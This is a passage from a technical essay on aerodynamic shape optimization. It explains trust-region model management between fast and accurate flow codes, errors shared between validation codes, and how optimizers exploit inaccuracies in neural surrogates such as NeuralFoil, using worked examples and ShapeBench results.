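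Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, require the corrected model to match the costly one at the current shape in both value and gradient. One way to achieve this is a correction that Chang and colleagues had proposed in 1993 for structural calculations. Let f_hi be the drag from the costly code, f_lo the drag from the cheap one and β = f_hi/f_lo their ratio. At the current shape x_k, the program computes β and its gradient, and then uses

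a(x) = [β(x_k) + ∇β(x_k) · (x − x_k)] f_lo(x)

as its model of the drag nearby.

Suppose there is one design variable, and at x = 0 the costly code computes 120 counts, falling by 5 counts per unit of x. The cheap code computes 80 counts, *rising* by 10 per unit, so on its own it would send the optimizer the wrong way. The ratio β is 1.5, and its slope is

(−5 − 1.5 × 10)/80 = −0.25.

The corrected model is therefore (1.5 − 0.25x) f_lo(x), which starts at 120 counts and falls by 5 per unit, as it should.

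The program now minimizes this model within a trust region, a limited distance from the current shape. Let that distance be 1, and let the cheap code give 92 counts at x = 1. The corrected model predicts 1.25 × 92 = 115 counts there, a gain of 5. A run of the costly code at x = 1 gives 119, so the step has delivered 1 count. The program computes

r = achieved reduction / predicted reduction = 1/5 = 0.2

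and decides what to do next. With the typical thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75 that Alexandrov and colleagues cite from the classical method, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Costly code at the new shape (counts) | Achieved reduction | r | New shape | Next trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115.5 | 4.5 | 0.90 | Keep | Larger |
| 119.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | Keep | As long as the last step |
| 119.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 | Keep | Smaller |
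| 122.0 | −2.0 | −0.40 | Discard | Smaller |

The program therefore keeps a step that delivers a fifth of the predicted improvement, and does not shrink the region. The threshold can be this low because the program recalculates the correction to the low-fidelity code before the next step. At x = 1 the true ratio is 119/92, or 1.29, whereas the old correction used 1.25. A cautious engineer could raise the lower threshold to 0.25, and the same step would then shorten the next one.

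Shrinking the region works because the two models agree to first order at the current shape, so their disagreement grows roughly as the square of the distance from it. In the example, they disagree by 4 counts at a distance of 1. At a quarter of that distance, they would disagree by about 0.25 counts against a predicted gain of about 1.2, and r would rise to 0.8. A short enough step must succeed unless the better model's gradient is already zero. However, the predicted gains become very small near the optimum, and once they drop below the better model's grid error, r is mostly noise.

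Many ordinary optimizers choose a direction and, if the drag rises, back up along it. Alexandrov and colleagues explain why this is unsafe when a less accurate model guides the search. The search on that model may go from shape A to B and then to C. The first leg leaves A in a direction that lowers the drag computed by the more accurate model, but the straight line from A to C may not, so backing up along it might never help. A trust-region method avoids this by solving the problem again within a smaller region, which allows the direction to change.

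### Conditions for convergence and measured savings

If the method converges, it converges to a stationary point of the high-fidelity model, where the gradient of that model's drag is zero. Alexandrov and colleagues show that it converges to such a point from any starting shape under fairly mild conditions. The high-fidelity drag must be bounded below and vary smoothly with the shape, and the curvature of the corrected models must stay bounded. The corrected model must match the high-fidelity drag and its gradient at every new starting point. Each step must also achieve at least a fixed fraction of the improvement that a simple downhill step would give within the region.

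They proved this only for problems without constraints and left the constrained case for later work, but wing design always has constraints. A flow code can also violate the smoothness condition. On the benchmark airfoils with two possible flows, a tiny change in shape could make the computed drag jump. A stationary point may also be a false minimum created by the high-fidelity code's grid.

The proof doesn't establish how fast the method is. To measure that, Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, picked a case they expected to be close to the worst, an airfoil with a separate flap at Mach 0.75 and a Reynolds number of 9 million, where friction matters a great deal. RANS was the slower model and the Euler equations the faster one. The two design variables were the angle of attack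 and the height of the flap.

The two models gave different directions for changing the shape, much as in the example above. One RANS solution took about 21 minutes and its gradient 21 to 42 minutes, while an Euler solution took 23 seconds.

| Method | RANS solutions | RANS gradients | Euler solutions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimizer, RANS only | 14 | 13 | – | about 12 hours |
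| Model management | 3 | 3 | 19 | about 2.4 hours |

The fivefold saving surprised the group at first. They plotted the corrected Euler drag over the whole range of both variables and found that a single correction at the starting point had reversed the incorrect trend in the Euler drag. The first step reached the RANS optimum. The saving had been about threefold in their earlier tests on a wing and an airfoil, which used Euler codes on coarse and fine grids.

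The drag fell from 171 to 148 counts, but this does not show that the airfoil improved, because the problem did not hold lift fixed. The test was also easy, because with two variables a correction at one point has only two slopes to match. Alexandrov and colleagues acknowledged that they needed larger cases to show that the savings in computation did not depend on the problem being small, though they had already run the method with more than ten variables. In the worst case, the correction is useful only at the point where the program made it, and the slower code has to run at every step, as in an ordinary optimization.

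### Wind-tunnel tests of optimized shapes

Some optimized transonic shapes have done well in wind tunnels. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of wings* describes two new wings for the A-7, an American attack aircraft. Engineers tested them alongside the existing wing in the 11-foot transonic tunnel at NASA Ames, and the new wings met all their performance goals.

That is a real success, but an easier test than minimizing drag. The optimizer adjusted the wing until a potential-flow code computed the pressures that the designers had specified, and the designers could use their own judgment of what a boundary layer will tolerate when they chose those pressures. Matching pressures does not push an optimizer toward shapes whose drag the code underestimates. A wing can also meet a performance goal without delivering all of the predicted gain.

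*Design and wind tunnel test investigation of the modern supercritical airfoil* describes a series of airfoils that an optimization system designed to delay the drag rise and weaken the nose-down moment. In the wind tunnel, the design met its requirements and a modification improved its stall. Laminar flow also strongly affected the stall, so the stall result is harder to apply to an aircraft, whose boundary layer may turn turbulent in a different place.

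In *Analysis of a theoretically optimized transonic airfoil* (1978), Lores, Burdges and Shrewsbury of Lockheed-Georgia report on the inviscid optimization whose new upper surface fell short in the wind tunnel. After the test, they re-analyzed the design with a better model, a full-potential code with a correction for viscosity. They found that this code predicted the original airfoil fairly well but failed to compute the drag of the optimized surface accurately.

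An engineer who had validated the better code on the original airfoil would have had good reason to trust it, as with the coarse grid in the 2013 benchmark. But a code's accuracy on conventional airfoils is weak evidence that it will be accurate on an airfoil that an optimizer has made less conventional.

These tests are a small sample, and designers may be less inclined to publish failures. Flight tests that compare predicted and measured gains for an optimized transonic wing are even harder to find.

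### When both models share an error

Both Lockheed codes solved the full potential equation, so they shared any fault in how it treats shocks. The viscous correction may also have been at fault. In either case, the re-analysis was less independent than its extra physics made it seem.

Let the design code compute a gain of G + s + u, where G is the true gain, s an error that both codes share and u an error of the design code alone. The better code computes G + s + v, with an error v of its own. The difference between the two is

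u − v,

and s has canceled. Suppose the design code predicts a gain of 20 counts, of which 7 are real, 5 come from its crude transition prediction and 8 from a turbulence model that both codes use. If the better code has no other error, it predicts 15 counts. The engineer has found a 5-count error, will probably feel reassured that three quarters of the gain survived, and still expects more than twice the true gain.

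The value of checking a shape with a second model depends on how accurate that model is and how it differs from the first. A different kind of code is more useful when the shape's predicted performance depends on something the two codes treat differently, such as separation near the trailing edge.

Model management still has this problem, because it treats the better model as the truth. Alexandrov and colleagues put "true" in quotation marks when they apply it to that model. The optimizer now minimizes the drag computed by the better model, so the inequality e(a) ≤ e(b) applies to that model's errors instead of the simpler model's. If the better model's errors are smaller, the optimizer has less to exploit. But the better model can no longer serve as an independent check on the result, since the optimizer has already used it to choose the shape.

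Re-analysis can lose its independence in the same way, though more slowly. An engineer who re-analyzes one finished design gets a fair test of it. But an engineer who re-analyzes ten and keeps the best has used the better code to select the design, so the code's estimate of that design's performance will tend to be too good because of the optimizer's curse.

A wind tunnel test shares fewer errors with the codes, but it adds some of its own from the tunnel walls, the model's supports and often a Reynolds number well below that of flight. If the engineer tests the original and optimized airfoils in the same tunnel at the same conditions, any error common to both measurements cancels in the difference between them, which can then be compared with the improvement the optimizer predicted.

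## Optimizing against learned approximations of a flow solver

Model management corrects a fast code around one shape at a time and keeps returning to a slower, more accurate one during the search. With a neural surrogate, engineers run the slower code only before the search. The surrogate is a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which they fit to the stored flow solutions. It computes drag in milliseconds and the gradient of drag in little more time. An optimizer can therefore try far more shapes, which also gives it more chances to find shapes whose drag the network predicts wrongly.

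### Why a small test error is not enough

Training starts from a large collection of shapes and flight conditions, with the flow code's result for each. Engineers set some of these cases aside as a test set. A training program uses the rest to adjust the network's weights step by step, reducing the difference between the network's output and the flow code's. The average error on the test set measures how accurate the network is on cases not used in training.

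But the test shapes come from the same random procedure as the training shapes, whereas the optimizer picks the shape with the lowest predicted drag, so it favors shapes whose drag the network underestimates. An average error can hide these underestimates. If a network predicts half the true drag for one shape in 1,000 and the exact drag for the others, its mean error is 0.05%, yet an optimizer that can reach the bad shape will probably choose it.

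The error can also grow quickly outside the training data. Suppose a shape has one design variable x and a true drag of 100 − 8x + x³ counts. Engineers compute the drag at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 and fit a parabola to the results:

100 − 8.5x + 1.5x².

For x between 0 and 1, this surrogate's error is at most 0.05 counts. Its minimum is at x = 2.83, where it predicts 88 counts but the true drag is 100, so the whole gain of 12 counts is false.

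Here the optimizer has obviously left the training range. With many variables, this is harder to see because no data set can fill the space. An airfoil described by 18 numbers has 262,144 combinations at a single flight condition, even if each number takes only two values. A shape can be far from any training shape even when every variable is within its training range.

### NeuralFoil and its confidence output

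Sharpe and Hansman of MIT built NeuralFoil to imitate XFOIL, partly because XFOIL is hard to use directly in an optimizer. XFOIL sometimes fails to converge, and its computed drag has the small ripples that Adler and colleagues found. NeuralFoil always returns an answer, and its output is smooth.

Each airfoil in the training data was a random mix of three from a database of 2,174, with its thickness varied and its shape perturbed. The angle of attack, the Reynolds number and the transition threshold N were also random. This gave about 7.9 million cases, which took a day to run on a computing cluster. XFOIL converged in 56% of them. The largest version of the network analyzes 100,000 cases in 12 seconds on a laptop, compared with 42 minutes for XFOIL.

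According to *NeuralFoil*, the mean drag error of this version relative to XFOIL is 0.37% on 189 easy cases, all with standard NACA airfoils at an angle of 5 degrees. The error is about five times as high, 2.0%, on the test set of about 396,000 cases, which includes many stalled airfoils and sensitive transition points.

NeuralFoil also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The network learned it from the record of which cases XFOIL had managed to solve, including the 44% it had not. If r is the network's raw score for a case, the confidence is

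1 / (1 + e^(d² − r)), with d² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the list of inputs, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of the training inputs, so d measures distance from the average training case in units of the data's spread. Far from the data, r changes only linearly with distance while d² grows quadratically, so the confidence approaches zero. If an engineer requires a confidence above 0.90, for example, r must exceed d² by at least 2.2. The optimizer then has to stay where XFOIL would probably converge and where training cases are not too far away.

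This constraint is useful, but the confidence does not estimate the drag error. XFOIL may converge easily on a shape for which the network predicts the wrong drag. The same network also produces the confidence, so an optimizer may find shapes for which the confidence is too high.

As a test, *NeuralFoil* repeated Drela's six-point problem for the Daedalus airfoil with 18 shape variables. The optimization took about seven seconds. Re-analysis with XFOIL confirmed the predicted performance, which was close to that of an airfoil optimized with XFOIL itself and to that of Drela's own DAE-11. The airfoils optimized with NeuralFoil and XFOIL both had a slight hollow in the lower surface near 15% of the chord, where the aircraft's plastic film covering would lift off the ribs. Because the optimization problem lacked a requirement to prevent this, the hollow is not evidence against the network.

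However, the test was fairly easy. The optimizer had only eight main shape parameters per surface, so it could hardly have made bumps as narrow as Drela's, whatever errors the network had.

### Airfoils in ShapeBench

*ShapeBench* is a harder test, with 103 optimization tasks in eight categories, from airfoils to cars and whole aircraft. Each task has a surrogate, and most also have a slower code for checking the final shape. The benchmark compares classical optimizers with three in which a large language model reads the results so far and proposes new shapes. In ShapeEvolve, the benchmark's own method, a second language model also writes small search programs that the optimizer runs and reuses if they work.

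No optimizer was best in every setting. The average correlation between the optimizers' rankings in different settings was 0.013, so an optimizer's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. Two of the language-model optimizers found no acceptable shape for the Daedalus problem.

The single-point airfoil task maximizes the lift-to-drag ratio at an angle of attack of 5 degrees, a Reynolds number of 10 million and Mach 0.2. Lift is free to vary. The thinnest and most strongly cambered airfoils had both the highest predicted ratios and the lowest confidence, which explains the meaningless ratios that the unconstrained runs produced. The benchmark therefore combines a confidence limit of 0.90 with limits on thickness, pitching moment, edge angles and waviness, and maximizes

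C_L/C_D − 500 Σ v_k,

where v_k is the fraction by which the shape violates limit k. An airfoil with a confidence of 0.45 misses the limit by half and loses 250 points. If its predicted ratio is 600, it scores 350.

Four methods (a gradient method, Bayesian optimization, a particle swarm and ShapeEvolve) reached predicted ratios between 255 and 364. A further gradient search from each result brought all four to about 360, but XFOIL then gave about 327. The surrogate overstated the best ratio by roughly 9% of the predicted value, and the discrepancy reached about 18% for some shapes explored during the searches.

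Errors in lift and drag can compound in the lift-to-drag ratio. If the network overstates lift by 4% and understates drag by 5%, the ratio is 9.5% too high (1.04/0.95 ≈ 1.095). *ShapeBench* also attributes the gap to strong camber and to the edge of the confidence region, where the surrogate is least reliable. An optimizer often finishes at that edge because the constraint stops it from going further.

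The four methods produced practically identical refined airfoils, so their agreement on the 9% loss counts as one measurement, not four. The loss would be larger than 9% if measured as a share of the improvement over an ordinary airfoil.

The network's pitching-moment coefficient was also off by 0.003 to 0.005 near the constraint limit, enough for an airfoil to meet the requirement in NeuralFoil and fail it in XFOIL. The final gradient search therefore used a limit of −0.125 instead of −0.133.

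On the multipoint task, a version of the Daedalus problem, the gap was much smaller, at most 2.67% across the best airfoils from all methods. For the four best, it was below 0.5%, and XFOIL ranked them in the same order as NeuralFoil. This task fixes the lift at each point, so the optimizer cannot raise its score by adding more and more camber and lift, which would take it to the edge of the data. The small gap and matching ranking are probably due as much to this formulation as to the network.

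*ShapeBench* treats XFOIL as the ground truth in these comparisons. But NeuralFoil was trained on XFOIL data, so it learned XFOIL's errors along with its physics, and comparing the two codes cannot reveal those shared errors. The single-point task is at a Reynolds number of 10 million, about where Adler and colleagues began to expect that airfoils optimized with XFOIL would have separation that XFOIL misses. The ratio of 327 may therefore still be too high. Both codes also use the same assumed transition threshold, N = 9.

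### A car and a flying wing

In the car task, four optimizers reshaped an estate car to minimize its drag coefficient. The surrogate came from DrivAerStar, a data set of 12,000 simulations, and was trained on 1,200 of them. Its average error was 2.6% for estate cars. All four optimizers converged on nearly the same body, with a drag coefficient of about 0.065, compared with roughly 0.25 to 0.35 for ordinary passenger cars. The rear of the optimized body drooped until it almost touched the road.

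The value is low partly because of how the task was defined. The optimizer could shrink the whole car to 80% of its size, and did, but the task still divided the drag by the original frontal area of 2.37 square meters. A car scaled to 80% has 64% of the frontal area, so its drag coefficient would come out about a third lower even with the same proportions. Dividing by the smaller area gives a coefficient of about 0.10, which is still far too low to believe.

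The rest is probably model exploitation. Of the 20 shape parameters, 13 were at the ends of their allowed ranges. If the training cars had their parameters spread evenly and independently, the chance that a given car had all 13 within a tenth of the range from those same ends is 10⁻¹³. The training set almost certainly contained nothing similar.

When parameters end up at their limits, the predicted drag may be wrong, but a task without requirements for ground clearance or cabin space can also have a true optimum there. When the benchmark's developers narrowed the ranges, even more parameters went to the limits, which is consistent with either explanation. Telling the two apart would require a flow calculation, but the developers had no flow solver for this task because the original simulations had used commercial software under a restricted license. They relied on automatic checks and a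 language model that examined the shape and pressure plots. One automatic check passed the drag coefficient as plausible because it accepted anything from 0 to 1.5.

For a blended wing body, an aircraft whose wing and fuselage form one shape, basic theory provides a stronger check. The surrogate had learned from 8,830 RANS solutions. When the optimizers minimized total drag, they produced a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio of about 1.02 and a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. The lift coefficient was about 0.206. By the formula C_L²/(πA), induced drag alone should be at least

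0.206² / (π × 1.02) = 0.013,

more than three times the predicted total.

The benchmark's developers then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5. The predicted drag rose to between 0.006 and 0.007, but induced drag at that aspect ratio is 0.0054, which leaves very little for friction and pressure drag. The constraint had removed one false optimum, and the optimizers moved to another in a different corner of the design space, again with at least four parameters at their limits. Classical and language-model methods behaved alike in both cases, so changing the optimizer is unlikely to fix a fault in the surrogate.

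### Choosing the training shapes

Engineers can also choose training shapes that resemble those the optimizer will search for, instead of constraining the search. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of doing this. They trained a small network on the airfoils from each method, used it to optimize a NACA 0012 airfoil at Mach 0.85 and zero incidence, and re-simulated the results with the Euler code that had produced the training data.

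Two of the sets came from random changes to the NACA 0012, within wide ranges for one and narrow ranges for the other. A third contained 50 existing airfoils chosen at random, most of them designed for other purposes. For the last set, Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples through many small corrections. They trained it on the same 50 airfoils and used it to generate 500 new ones. At each step of generation, an extra correction steered the shape toward a maximum thickness of no more than 12% of the chord.

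| Training airfoils | Predicted lift-to-drag ratio | Simulated ratio | Prediction error | R² along the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from wide random changes | 6.43 | 6.62 | −3% | 0.33 |
| 500 from narrow random changes | 6.73 | 6.94 | −3% | 0.80 |
| 50 existing airfoils | 4.87 | 5.84 | −17% | 0.20 |
| 500 from the diffusion model | 8.26 | 7.72 | +7% | 0.96 |

R² measures how closely the predictions matched the simulated values over the course of the optimization, with 1 for perfect agreement. The diffusion set gave the best airfoil and by far the best R², but it was also the only one that led the network to predict a higher ratio than the simulation gave. These results are compatible because the simulated ratio rose from about 0.6 to 7.7 during the search, and a network that tracks such a large rise will have a high R² even if its prediction is 7% too high at the end.

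For all four sets, most of the predicted gain also appears in the Euler code. The gain was easy to achieve because the NACA 0012 should have no lift at zero incidence, so almost any camber improves the ratio. Wei and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the workflow, not as finished transonic designs.

The three pessimistic predictions don't contradict the selection effect, because that effect compares the errors of two shapes and applies to the quantity the optimizer minimized. Apart from penalties, that quantity was C_D² − C_L², not the negative of the lift-to-drag ratio.

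### Retraining, penalties and limits on the region

Engineers can also run the flow code on the shape the optimizer chose, add the result to the training data and train again. In the earlier example, the first search ended at x = 2.83 with a true drag of 100 counts. Fitting a new parabola to this point and the two nearest old ones moves the minimum to x = 1.47, where the true drag is 91.4 counts. One extra flow calculation therefore brings the drag to within about 0.1 counts of the best possible value, 91.3.

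With 18 variables, each new shape corrects the surrogate only near that shape, and the next search may find a false optimum in another direction. The blended wing case suggests that this could happen repeatedly. The airfoil, car and diffusion experiments trained their networks once and never updated them, so they don't show how many rounds of retraining a real design would need. Bayesian optimization does refit a model after each evaluation, but in the car task the evaluations came from the fixed network, so refitting could only reproduce that network's errors.

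An uncertainty penalty needs no new flow solutions during the search. The optimizer minimizes

C(x) + kσ(x),

where σ is an estimate of the surrogate's error and k sets the caution. One way to obtain σ is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. They share their training data, though, so they can agree on a wrong answer. ShapeBench's confidence penalty works on the same principle. Together with the other limits, it brought the predicted ratio down from between 400 and 700 to about 360, much closer to XFOIL's 327. Because all the limits applied at once, the results don't show how much of this came from the confidence term.

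A cruder approach is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. NeuralFoil's core network does not model shocks, so near the speed of sound NeuralFoil relies on a simple formula that usually overestimates wave drag. This steers the optimizer away from thick airfoils with strong shocks, including any good ones, much as a fully turbulent RANS code steers it away from laminar airfoils.

Limiting the training region also trades performance for reliability. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, narrowing the random changes raised R² from 0.33 to 0.80 and kept the search stable, but the simulated ratio leveled off at about 6.9. With the wide changes, it reached about 7.5 before falling to 6.6. Errors in the network may have caused the decline, or the optimizer may have accepted a lower ratio for more lift, which its objective allowed. In either case, simulating every hundredth shape of the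 2,000-step search would have taken only 20 flow calculations and would have let an engineer keep an airfoil close to the peak.
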